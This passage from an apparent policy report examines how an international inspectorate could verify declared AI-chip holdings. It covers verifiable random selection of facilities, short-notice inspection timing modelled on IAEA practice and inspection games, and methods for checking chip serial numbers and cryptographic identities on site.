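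Karamuk and colleagues use a public seed this way in their own system for auditing private data, such as secret test questions for AI models. The owner commits to the data, and a beacon number published a few seconds later selects the items to reveal. The owner learns the selection immediately but can no longer change the data. A hash of a chip list gives weaker protection, because the owner can still change the chips themselves after committing to the list.

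A beacon is still useful if the inspectorate commits to a secret number of its own and combines it with an agreed future beacon number, such as the first one after noon on March 1. In an agreement among many states, one beacon number could replace a separate number from each state. A state that feared collusion between the beacon and the inspectorate could add its own number. The inspectorate must not take its secret number from the beacon, since NIST warns against using its public beacon to generate secret keys.

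### Dice and the election-audit precedent

Some US election offices check vote counts by drawing a random sample of paper ballots, and they generate the seed by rolling dice in public. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the order:

- On the tenth day after the election, counties using the standard method upload a list of their ballots, the electronic record of each vote, and the hashes of both files.
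- On the 13th day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits.
- By the end of that day, the state publishes the list of ballots to check, which SHA-256 has generated from the seed.

Counties have to finalize their data three days before anyone knows the random seed. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) recommends this order so that someone hiding manipulation can't know which data the auditors will examine. Anyone can repeat the draw. For example, the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* publishes the county's seed and refers observers to software that reproduces the sample.

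Drawing in public does little harm here because the ballots are in sealed containers, and the audit board checks the seals against a log. Data centers in daily use have no such seals. Dice would therefore suit the draw of serial numbers, when inspectors are already in the building, but not the draw of facilities.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function works like a hash function with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can compute the result, but anyone with the matching public key can check it (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*). The inspectorate would publish its public key before the draw and feed the state's number into the function to produce the seed. After the visit, it would reveal the seed with a proof that it was correct, without revealing the secret key.

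One key can serve any number of draws, which would help an inspectorate that drew a new facility every week. But anyone who stole the key could predict every later selection as soon as the state sent its number, whereas a stolen secret number exposes only one draw. In many designs, a dishonest owner can also choose a key that skews the results, as Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues show in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*. Hashing the output prevents this, assuming the hash function behaves like a random one.

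| Source of the seed | When the state can work out the selection | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, one of them secret | When the inspectorate reveals its number | The secret number may leak | Facilities |
| Public beacon alone | As soon as the beacon number appears | The state gets advance warning | Serial numbers |
| Beacon and a secret number | When the inspectorate reveals its number | The secret number may leak | Facilities in many states |
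| Verifiable random function | When the inspectorate reveals the seed | A stolen key exposes all later draws | Frequent draws of facilities |
| Public dice | As soon as the dice stop | The state gets advance warning | Serial numbers |

For ten visits a year, the best choice seems to be the method in which each side supplies a number and a commitment keeps either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's. This method is the easiest to explain to a government, and neither side has to trust an outside service.

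### Abandoned draws

The inspectorate learns the result at step 4, before the state does. If it dislikes the result, it could claim to have lost its secret number and ask for a new draw. A large site has a 20% chance of selection in a single draw, but an inspectorate that wanted that site and could make up to five draws would have a 67% chance of getting it.

Karamuk and colleagues calculate the same effect for a dishonest data owner. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and the audit examines 100, the owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw and 88% of the time with five. They propose naming each draw in advance and accepting only one commitment under that name. An unfinished draw then counts as a failed audit, even if a genuine fault caused it.

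An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, under which an inspectorate that failed to open its commitment would lose the visits from that draw. To guard against accidents, the inspectorate could split a backup of its number among five officials so that any three could rebuild it. *Random Beacons*, a set of technical notes, describes a similar use of secret sharing to recover the contribution of a participant that goes offline.

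The state gains little by withholding its number at step 3, since it does not yet know the selection. But it could still cause delay, so the agreement should name a future beacon number to use if the state misses its deadline.

The state has more to gain by stopping a visit after it receives notice. Suppose its only missing chips are at one large site. If it could report a fire there and get a new draw, the chance of a visit to that site would fall from 20% to 4%. The site should therefore stay selected, and inspectors should visit once it is safe.

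### Lists that change after the draw

The hash exposes any secret change to the facility list, but there may also be honest changes, such as when a site closes or a company discovers that it listed a hall twice. Eastlake recommends never renumbering a list after publication. If the draw selects an ineligible entry, the organizers skip it and continue the same procedure to find a replacement, so nobody chooses the replacement and the other selections stay the same.

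Inspectors should need a stronger reason to skip a selected data center than to skip a volunteer drawn for a committee, because a closed site's chips must have gone somewhere. If the state says that a selected site has closed, the inspectorate should skip it only if approved transfers made before the freeze account for all of its chips.

### Leaks, tickets and visas

Cryptography can't stop an employee of the inspectorate from telling the state which sites have been drawn. The inspectorate could limit what employees are able to leak by computing the selection as late as possible. Three officials could each hold part of the secret number, with a separate commitment to each part, so that no one could work out the seed alone. When the first trip approached, they could enter their parts into a computer with no network connection. The computer would calculate all ten destinations but show staff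 only the next one, so a leak would expose one visit instead of the whole year's.

Travel arrangements can reveal the destination even if no one leaks it. If the invented state had five regional airports with 20 facilities near each, a plane ticket would narrow the possible sites from 100 to 20. A visa application that named a city could do the same. A large team also suggests a large site.

The inspectorate can avoid these clues by making every trip look the same. Its inspectors could hold long-term visas that cover the whole country and always arrive at the same airport, in teams of the same size, with the same equipment. They would name the site only after landing, as in the INF and CFE treaties. They should also wait until then to book local flights, hotels and drivers, because the state could learn of the bookings from the companies involved.

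### What existing inspectorates do

The OPCW publishes its scoring formula and compares the plants it selects with those in each pool. Such comparisons could reveal a large, persistent bias but could not show that any single selection was fair. To show that, the OPCW would have to let states recompute the draw from a seed it could not have chosen.

Under New START, each side was free to choose where to inspect, so neither had to prove that its selection was fair. Inspectors protected their choice mainly by announcing it late. An international inspectorate that promises random selection has to prove that its draw is fair.

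Verifiable draws have gone further in domestic administration. Colorado audits its ballots this way after every statewide election and rolled 20 dice for its 2025 audit, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness* describes a working prototype for verifiable random selections that researchers developed with Chile's Comptroller General, the country's main public audit agency.

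## Timing and notice of visits

A secret draw hides the chosen site only until the inspectorate announces the visit. If the site has sent 1,000 chips to a secret hall and inspectors arrive three days after the announcement, the operator may have time to return them. An operator that knows inspectors come every March has even longer to do so. The IAEA has the same problem at nuclear plants and has moved some of its inspections from fixed dates to random dates with little warning.

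### Inspections on fixed dates

Under its standard agreement with a state, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5%, and at least one week's notice at other facilities.

*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, describes the timing of inspections at two nuclear sites in Lingen, Germany. At a store for spent nuclear fuel, inspectors verified the full inventory once a year and returned every three months to check the seals on a random sample of casks. At a factory that makes fuel for power plants, they also verified the inventory once a year, and visited every six to eight weeks in between.

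Regular visits limit how long missing material can go unnoticed, if the inspectors' sample includes it. But the operator can predict when they will happen, so it can remove something after one visit and return it before the next.

Two nuclear plants could also lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once or in quick succession. Lending is less of a problem with AI chips, because a borrowed chip has the wrong serial number. The main danger is that the operator brings back the missing chips for the inspection.

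### Random dates and short notice

Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has used a lighter system called integrated safeguards in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Under this system, random inspections replace some scheduled inspections. An inspection can have a random date without short notice, and vice versa.

| Type of visit | What triggers it | Notice |
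|---|---|---|
| Scheduled routine inspection | The calendar | At least a week, or 24 hours for the most sensitive material |
| Random interim inspection, as proposed for German spent-fuel stores | A draw that gives each store a 20% chance a year | 24 hours |
| Short-notice random inspection, mainly at fuel fabrication plants | A randomly chosen date | Less than for a scheduled inspection |
| Unannounced inspection | Random sampling | None before inspectors arrive |
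| Complementary access, under an additional agreement | A check for undeclared material or a question about a declaration | At least 24 hours, or usually two hours at a site that inspectors are already visiting |

The German proposal, which Avenhaus and Krieger report, shows how much random selection can reduce the number of interim visits. Germany was building spent-fuel stores at 12 power plants. Three interim visits a year to each store would total 36, whereas giving each store a 20% chance of a visit each year would average 2.4. The annual inventory check would remain, and European inspectors would make an interim visit of their own each year. A store would still have a 33% chance of going five years without a random visit from the IAEA.

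The IAEA chose 24 hours' notice for these stores because cameras record what happens between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival, and the inspectors review the recordings when they get there. Without cameras, the IAEA would use unannounced inspections.

### Mailbox declarations

Nuclear material passes through a fuel fabrication plant, so an inspector who comes on a random day sees only what is there that day. The IAEA therefore has operators submit their operating data in near real time, in reports called mailbox declarations. The operator makes each entry without knowing whether inspectors will check it. Together with short-notice random inspections, these declarations are meant to cover all transfers of nuclear material within the country, including the ones inspectors never see.

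A mailbox declaration deters cheating only if inspectors could still check it. If an operator could declare a shipment at noon and send it away an hour later, even two hours' notice would be too long. The material has to stay at the plant for at least as long as inspectors need to learn of the declaration and get there.

Random visits can be hard to fit around a plant's work. *Operator’s Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation* (Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues, 2016) describes a Japanese plant that turns plutonium solution into powder. In 2008, random inspections at short notice replaced the plant's scheduled ones, but the IAEA had designed the random inspections for periods when the plant was idle. When the plant restarted in 2014, the IAEA and the Japanese government agreed to inspections on fixed days. In exchange, the operator supplied remote monitoring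 data and more timely declarations. The operator reports that the new arrangement required no more inspection days and did not lower the detection probability, though it gave the operator's staff more work.

An operator in the middle of a long training run could also ask an AI inspectorate for fixed visit days. Fixed days would work less well for AI data centers, unless remote monitoring could show that no chips had left between visits.

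### Effects on inspectors' time

The IAEA measures inspection effort in person-days, each a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. Xerri and Nackaerts estimated in 2004 that integrated safeguards would save about 5% of these days overall and about 20% at reactors and plants making low-enriched fuel. One reason is that the target time for detecting missing spent fuel at power plants could rise from three months to a year.

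Later data suggest a larger effect. Between 1980 and 2022, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year, after adjusting for growth in the IAEA's workload. This is only a correlation, however, and the same calculation links remote data transmission to more inspection days, even though the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved 277 inspection days in 2010.

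The savings also come late, because a state qualifies for integrated safeguards only after the IAEA has examined its whole nuclear program, which typically requires several years of extra inspections. A new AI inspectorate should not expect to save money immediately by starting with a few random visits.

Getting inspectors to a site quickly is also difficult. Each IAEA inspector needs the approval of the agency's board and then of the state to be inspected. In 2021, pandemic quarantine took up 2,136 inspector-days, equal to about 15% of the time inspectors spent in the field. Visas can also prevent short-notice visits, because a state that takes a week to issue a visa knows a week ahead that inspectors are coming. The long-term visas suggested earlier would avoid this.

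Delays at the gate reduce how much inspectors can check. A one-day visit to a German spent-fuel store may leave only two or three hours for checking seals, enough for 24 to 36 seals at about five minutes each. If a store has 100 casks and one broken seal, inspectors have a 24% to 36% chance of finding it, and an hour spent waiting for an escort would lower that chance by 12 percentage points.

### Three conditions for data centers

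For short-notice visits to work at data centers, an agreement would need three rules.

**Declarations come before notice.** Each operator could send the inspectorate a hash of its current chip list every night. If inspectors then announced a visit at eight in the morning, the operator could not edit the list to show that 1,000 missing chips had left in an approved transfer, because the edited list would not match the hash. The invented state's 100 facilities would send 36,500 hashes a year to support ten visits, so the inventory system would have to send them automatically.

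No chips should enter or leave the site from the time an inspection is announced until the inspectors leave. Cameras at the doors and loading docks could record any that did, as they do at stores of nuclear material. The cameras might miss one chip in a backpack, but they would not miss truckloads of servers.

The freeze would be a small burden on operators. At the 0.45% annual failure rate mentioned earlier, a site with 100,000 chips replaces one or two a day, and staff could still install spares that were already on the site's list.

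The effective notice period runs from when the state learns which site will be inspected to when inspectors reach the racks, and it should last only hours. An agreement that sets two hours' notice but allows a long safety briefing and a search for the right key gives the state half a day in practice. Agreements should therefore set a deadline for reaching the racks as well as the gate.

### What an operator can change in 2, 24 and 72 hours

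Suppose one of the invented state's large sites has sent some of its 20,000 chips to a secret hall. Each server holds eight chips. Crews at each end can remove or install ten servers an hour, and trucks leave every hour. These rates are assumptions, and a state that planned to cheat might work faster by hiring larger crews and having them practice.

| Notice | Chips returned from a hall next door | Chips returned from a hall four hours away |
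|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 1,840 | 1,520 |
| 72 hours | 5,680 | 5,360 |

If 1,000 chips are missing and inspectors check 100, the detection probability is over 99% with two hours' notice, even if the missing chips are in a hall next door. With 24 hours' notice it is zero, because the operator can return every chip. If 5,000 are missing, the operator needs more than 24 hours to return them all, but can do it in 72.

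Returning only some of the chips helps the operator very little. To reduce the detection probability to 10%, it could leave at most about 21 of the 20,000 chips missing. A state that takes many chips therefore needs either long notice or a nearby hall.

Newer equipment may shorten these times. A thousand chips fill about 14 of the rack-sized, 72-chip machines described earlier, and a crew that could move each rack whole might return them all within a day. The inspectorate could check this estimate by timing crews during approved transfers.

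Two hours' notice still gives staff time to edit records, switch labels or carry chips over from another building on the same campus. Nightly declarations and electronic serial numbers protect against this kind of cheating better than shortening the notice further would. With 24 hours' notice, the operator could drive chips in from most of the country, and with 72 hours it could fly them in from abroad.

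About 12 hours' notice, with cameras and a freeze on movements, seems a reasonable compromise for most sites. If the operator refuses cameras, the inspectorate should insist on giving two hours' notice or none.

### Dresher's inspection game

Short notice stops the state from reacting to a visit, but the state can still wait to cheat until the visits are over. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, used game theory to study how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over time.

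The game has n periods and m visits. In each period, the inspectorate decides whether to use a visit, and the state decides whether to cheat. The state plans to cheat only once and sees every visit as it happens. If it cheats in a period without a visit, it gains 1. If it cheats during a visit, inspectors always catch it, it loses b, and the game ends. If it never cheats, it gets 0. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) describes the same game as a contest between a smuggler and a customs inspector.

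von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution. Let

s(n, m) = C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. While the inspectorate has fewer visits left than periods:

chance of a visit now = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

state's expected gain = C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

With one visit, three periods and a penalty of 1 (the value Dresher used), s(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4, so the inspectorate should visit in the first period with probability 1/4. If it doesn't, it should visit in the second with probability 1/3. If it still hasn't visited, it goes in the last period. The overall probabilities for the three periods are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

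| Plan for one visit | Chance in each period | State's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Known date in the last period | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Equal chances | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Dresher's solution | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.50 |

If inspectors are equally likely to make their one visit in any of the three periods, they use it up too early. When the state gets through the first period without a visit, there is a 50% chance that inspectors come in the second, and the state can then cheat in the third with no risk. Under Dresher's solution, the state has the same expected gain whether it cheats immediately or waits.

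With one visit and 12 months, the formula gives each month from January to November a chance of 1 in 13, and December a chance of 2 in 13, or 15%. If the penalty rises from 1 to 5, December's chance rises to 6 in 17, or 35%. When the penalty is harsh, even a small chance of a visit deters the state, so the inspectorate can wait longer before visiting.

When the penalty is 1, the state's expected gain is 0.85 with one visit, 0.70 with two, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. It reaches zero only with a visit every month, because with fewer visits the state can hope to wait until the last one has passed.

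These results are for a single site where any visit would reveal the cheating. Ten visits spread over 100 facilities give much weaker protection, although the reason for keeping some visits in reserve is the same.

### Whether to hold visits back

In von Stengel's version, the state can cheat repeatedly until it is caught, gaining a different amount each time. The inspectorate's best probabilities of inspecting stay the same. This helps because inspectors who skip a month usually can't tell whether the state cheated during it.

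The inspectorate does even better if it publicly commits to these chances but keeps the dates secret. Von Stengel shows that the state then obeys as long as any visits remain, provided that being caught is worse for the state than obeying and that the inspectorate prefers that no violation occur. An unused visit is therefore valuable as a deterrent, even if inspectors find nothing when they make it.

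Inspectors should sometimes use their visits early instead of holding them back. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a polluter who has one truckload of waste each day and can either dump it in a river or pay for legal disposal. A polluter who is caught pays a fine, and the game continues. The inspector should visit with the same probability each day until the visits run out. If legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, an inspector with one visit in 20 days should use it on the first day with probability one half. An AI agreement is more like von Stengel's game, since one proven violation would probably lead to much closer inspection.

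All these games assume that inspectors catch the state only if they visit in the same period as the violation. This fits a state that borrows chips for a month of secret training and then returns them. If the state moves the chips permanently, they stay missing, and any later visit can reveal the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore measure instead how long the violation lasts before inspectors detect it.

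In their model of the German store, inspectors verify everything at the end of the year and can also visit after three, six or nine months. The state chooses when to start the violation. The table shows the longest average detection delay the state can achieve if every visit detects the violation.

| Visits before the annual inventory check | Average time to detection |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
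| One, on a known date after six months | 6 months |
| One, on a random date that the state can see pass | 6 months |
| One, on a random date, if the state must fix its plan in January | 5.5 months |
| Three, every three months | 3 months |

To achieve the average delay of 5.5 months, the three dates must have probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The last date is the least likely because a late visit leaves a permanent gap open for longer, which is the opposite of Dresher's solution. Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982) studies inspections that can happen at any moment and are not seen by the other side. If there is one such visit during the year and a full check at the end, the average delay falls to about 4.4 months, and the visit should always come in the first seven and a half months.

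Random dates therefore do little to speed up detection of a permanent gap. If the operator knows when the visit has taken place, random dates do no better than a fixed mid-year date. Their advantage is that the operator cannot return the chips just before inspectors arrive, but long notice would remove this advantage.

The average delay also depends on how likely inspectors are to notice the violation on each visit. If they have only a 50% chance on each of the three quarterly visits, the average delay is 5.6 months, about the same as with one perfect visit on a random date.

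An AI inspectorate would probably not check every chip at the end of each year, so the delays would be longer. A large site in the invented state has a 20% chance of a visit each year, so it would wait about five years on average. Shifting visits by a few months changes that wait little, so the inspectorate can reasonably choose its dates to counter borrowing and keep a visit or two for the end of the year.

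### Operators' objections

Operators might object that a guard who has to admit strangers at short notice could let in an impostor. To reduce that risk without revealing the date of a visit, the state could approve a list of inspectors in advance, as states do with IAEA inspectors, and guards could check each visitor against it.

Inspections could also reduce uptime. A large training run uses many chips together, so unplugging one server could interrupt work on thousands of others. Inspectors can avoid most interruptions by reading serial numbers electronically. If they need to remove a server, they could watch it until the run next saves its progress, provided the agreement limits the wait to a few hours. Checking 100 chips at a site with 20,000 involves only 0.5% of them.

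The harder objection to surprise visits is that they could expose secrets. Customers' contracts may restrict who can approach their servers, and operators would have no time to hide sensitive equipment. The IAEA handles this through managed access, which lets a state protect commercial secrets, safety and physical security as long as inspectors can still do their job. At uranium enrichment plants, where centrifuge designs are highly sensitive, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice under rules that protect the technology.

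Data centers could prepare in the same way. An operator could agree in advance which screens to switch off and which cages to cover, and staff could practice doing it within an hour. The operator should not be able to cover the serial numbers or add new restrictions after the announcement. States would also have to make sure that customers' contracts allow inspections, or an operator could cite one to keep inspectors out.

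Operators' strongest objection is the cost of being ready. Ten of the invented state's 100 facilities receive a visit each year, but all 100 need accurate lists every night and someone on call who can open every cage. Very large sites have staff on duty around the clock anyway. For a small site with 1,000 chips and a 1% chance of a visit, the expense is harder to justify, and 24 hours' notice with a camera on the door may be enough.

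## Checking the selected chips on site

At the data center, inspectors have to match each selected serial number to a physical chip. An operator that is missing chips may claim that the list is wrong or that the chips are away for repair, or may show inspectors something that only looks like the right chip.

### From the gate to the record

A visit could go as follows:

1. Inspectors compare the site's current chip list with the state's declaration and with the hash that the operator sent the night before. Approved transfers should explain every difference.
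2. The operator freezes the list and stops all movements of chips.
3. The two sides draw the serial numbers together.
4. The operator takes inspectors to the hall, rack, server and slot that the list gives for each chip.
5. Inspectors read the chip's identity.
6. Inspectors record the chip as present, accounted for elsewhere or unaccounted for.

Like the facility list, the chip list has to be frozen before the sample is drawn, or the operator could dismiss a missing chip as a typing error. Inspectors also shouldn't accept substitutes for selected chips, because that would let the operator choose the sample. If a selected chip is in a locked cage that nobody can open before the inspectors leave, they should count it as unaccounted for rather than check a chip from the next rack.

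*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a similar visit for export control. Before the inspection, the company provides its export license, inventory, rack map, shipping logs and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. On site, inspectors check the escorts' credentials and then the serial numbers. They take time-stamped photographs with location data and save images of the matching inventory records. Their report lists the chips checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

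Asking only the selected site for documents would reveal where inspectors were going. Under an agreement with surprise visits, every site would therefore have to keep these documents on file with the inspectorate.

According to the paper, a visit can expose a violation even without a good inventory if the building is too small for the chips it should contain. For example, a hall with room for 200 racks of 72 chips can hold at most 14,400 chips, so it cannot contain 20,000.

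### Whole racks or single chips

A hall contains rows of racks, each rack holds several servers, and each server holds several chips. The number of chips in a rack varies from 72 in the Nvidia machine described earlier to as many as 144 in a Dell system announced in June 2026, according to Network World's *Nvidia*.

Checking whole racks saves time. Suppose it takes ten minutes to reach and open a rack and one minute to check each chip. One inspector could check two full 72-chip racks in under three hours. Checking one chip in each of 144 racks would take about 26 hours, a pace close to the 50 chips a day assumed earlier.

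But if chips go missing a rack at a time, the design effect is 72, so checks on 144 chips in two racks give only as much information as checks on two chips chosen at random across the site.

The table shows the detection probability in a hall with 200 racks of 72 chips, where 288 of the 14,400 chips (2%) are missing.

| How the 288 chips went missing | Two full racks | 144 chips at random | One chip from each of 144 racks |
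|---|---|---|---|
| Four whole racks | 4% | 95% | over 99% |
| Eight chips from each of 36 racks | 33% | 95% | 95% |
| Scattered at random | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Checking one chip per rack is at least as good as the other methods in every row. If 26 hours is too long, inspectors could check one chip in each of 72 racks, which would take one inspector 13 hours. They would have an 84% chance of detecting the loss of four whole racks and a 77% chance if the missing chips were scattered.

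Whole machines seem likely to go missing, because chips are most useful in the machines built for them. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips had turned up in a Shanghai data center. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia.

A missing rack also leaves a visible gap. Inspectors can count 200 racks in a few minutes, so they should do this on every visit. To hide the removal, the operator would then have to fill the gap with something like older machines or empty cases, and inspectors would have to recognize the substitutes.

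### Three ways to read a chip's identity

| Method | What inspectors do | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Read the serial number on the hardware | Print a copy of the label |
| Number from the device | Ask the chip for its number through the server | Alter the software that reports the number |
| Cryptographic answer | Send a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key | Forward the random number to the real chip somewhere else |

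A March 2026 US indictment alleges that inspectors saw non-working replicas, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China. A matching label is therefore weak evidence that the right chip is there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

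Reading the number electronically would expose a replica that doesn't work, but the operator controls the server's software and could make it report any number. Inspectors can make this harder by starting the server from their own drive.

The cryptographic method relies on a secret key inside each chip. Inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and inspectors check the signature with a matching public key that the maker has certified. A recording of an old answer won't work, because the number is new each time. But the server could forward the number over the network to the real chip in a secret hall and pass back its answer. To prevent this, inspectors should disconnect the server from the network before they send the number.

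Disconnecting 100 servers could disrupt a lot of work. The paper suggests screening chips by serial number first, then confirming with cryptographic checks. If 5% of the site's chips were fake, inspectors who read the labels on all 100 of their chips and then confirmed only ten, chosen at random, would have a 40% chance of finding a fake. They would need to confirm 59 to have a 95% chance.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

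Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that makes cryptographic checks remotely. Owners install it on their servers. According to Nvidia, it collects signed measurements from each chip, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. At Colossus 1, the Memphis data center described earlier, it could cover the 30,000 B200s but not the 200,000 older chips.

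On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that customers can use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." (BIS is the US Bureau of Industry and Security.) Nvidia also said it would continue to check at customers' sites that its products were still where they were allowed to be.

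TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties. The company's announcement also gave no start date and did not explain how audits will check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

The tool may help US export officials, but an inspectorate that can't rely on the chips' maker, Nvidia, would learn much less from it. Nvidia certifies the chips' keys and runs the service that checks whether each chip passes. If China were inspecting the United States, it would have to trust a US company. The program on the servers is open source, so an inspectorate could study it and build its own service to check the answers, but the keys would still come from Nvidia.

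The evidence of a chip's location is weaker than the evidence of its identity. According to *Inventory*, a page of Nvidia's user guide, the customer's own installation supplies the "compute zone" label that groups machines by site. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company has also developed a way to estimate location from network delays, but it does not automatically receive location data from every user. A signal in optical fiber travels about 100 kilometers and back in a millisecond, so even a small timing error prevents this method from distinguishing neighboring buildings.

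The tool's coverage is also limited. Nvidia reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide count cited earlier. It does not cover Huawei's or Google's chips, or any Nvidia chip whose owner hasn't installed the program.

Even if Nvidia physically checks its customers' chips, an inspectorate would have to do its own count to know whether Nvidia's was right. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips at one customer, Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion, and that Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

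### Sending selected chips to the inspectors

Inspectors can examine selected chips more closely if owners send them to a nearby US office, as in the return requests described earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that BIS set up a registry of chip owners and draw serial numbers from it. Owners would have to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to ship a chip from a forbidden location. Staff would check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

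The paper rates this method's effectiveness as high, the same rating it gives on-site inspections, although nobody yet uses it in export control. The offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. The paper suggests limiting the cost by starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A late or missing chip would lead to further investigation or an on-site inspection.

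An AI inspectorate could send a courier to collect the selected chip from its declared building within two hours of the request. The owner would then not have time to bring the chip from a secret hall four hours away.

At the end of a visit, inspectors could also take a few of the selected chips to a laboratory for examination. This may be awkward with newer machines. A GB200 board carries two AI chips and a general-purpose processor, so inspectors would have to remove all three to take one.

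### Spares, failed chips and repairs

A selected chip may be missing from its slot for a good reason. An agreement should settle in advance what counts as proof of such a reason, or inspectors will have to argue about it on site.

| Where the chip is | How it should count | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| In the storeroom, as a spare | Present | Inspectors put it in a test server and get a cryptographic answer |
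| On site but broken | Present | Serial number on the chip itself, and a fault report dated before notice of the visit |
| Away for repair | Accounted for elsewhere | Approved transfer, carrier's receipt and live video from the repair shop |

Broken chips are the easiest to fake because they can't answer a cryptographic challenge. An operator could relabel scrap chips and present them in place of chips it has sent away. If a selected chip doesn't work, inspectors should therefore be able to take it to a laboratory.

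For chips under repair, inspectors could use the paper's "auditor-directed video walkthroughs", in which staff carry a camera and follow instructions they could not have predicted. For example, an inspector might ask them to hold up a code next to the chip, which would make it harder to substitute a recorded or AI-generated video.

The number of selected chips away for repair can also help inspectors spot false repair claims. The 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year. If each repair took a month, seven or eight chips would be away at any time. A random sample of 100 would include one of them about 4% of the time, and two or more less than once in a thousand visits. If two selected chips are away for repair, inspectors should ask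 for proof of every repair at the site. Newer chips may fail more often, so the inspectorate would need up-to-date failure rates before treating two absent chips as suspicious.

### From the floor to the list

So far, inspectors have started with the list and looked for the chips. To find undeclared chips in the same building, they have to start with chips in the hall and look them up on the list.

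The large site from the earlier example declares only 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. Inspectors would not have to count every chip there, because looking up five random chips from the floor would give them a 97% chance of finding an undeclared one. If the site declared all 20,000 but held another 1,000 undeclared chips, inspectors would need about 60 checks for a 95% chance.

Inspectors have no complete list of the chips on the floor, but they could number the rack positions on the site plan, number the slots in every rack from 1 to 144, and draw a position and a slot together at random. If the slot is empty or doesn't exist, they draw both again. If they instead drew a rack and then picked one of its chips, a chip in a 144-chip rack would be half as likely to be chosen as one in a 72-chip rack.

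An operator could put a declared chip's serial number on an undeclared chip. The list gives the slot of every declared chip, so inspectors would notice that the number belonged in a different slot. A chip delivered on the morning of the inspection might also be missing from the list, but an approved transfer would show that it was new.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors should draw a separate sample of floor positions, including storerooms and loading docks, since an undeclared chip may still be in its box. Checking whether the chip next to each selected one is on the list of declared chips, while its rack is open, would save time. But it would miss any rack that contained only undeclared chips, because nothing on the list would lead inspectors to open it.

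## Repeating the selection year after year

An agreement could run for decades, so the inspectorate has to decide how much one year's visits should affect the next. In the invented state, selection by size sends three of each year's ten visits to the 15 large sites. The inspectorate could make a fresh draw every year, regardless of past visits. Or it could use rotation, returning to a site only after visiting all the others.

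### Rotation or fresh draws

Rotation covers all 15 large sites in five years. But the state hosts every visit, so it knows which sites are left. A site that inspectors have not yet reached has a 20% chance of a visit in the first year, 25% in the second, 33% in the third, 50% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. In that last year, the state knows before the draw which three sites inspectors will visit. It also knows that they will not visit the other 12, which hold 240,000 chips.

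If inspectors visit each site once per five-year cycle and keep the same order in every cycle, each site goes uninspected for the four years after a visit. Shuffling the order between cycles makes the gap between visits vary from one year to nine, but operators of sites visited in the first year of a cycle still know they won't be inspected again until the cycle ends.

If inspectors draw a new sample every year, each large site has a 20% chance of a visit each year, even if it was visited the year before. But coverage is uneven. A given site has a 0.8^5 = 0.33 probability of going five years without a visit, so about five of the 15 large sites would still be unvisited after five years. Inspectors would need almost 16 years on average to reach all of them.

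### How detection builds up

Suppose a violation lasts c years at a site with a yearly selection chance of p. With fresh draws, the probability that inspectors visit the site at least once during the violation is:

1 − (1 − p)^c

| Site | Yearly chance | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.20 | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
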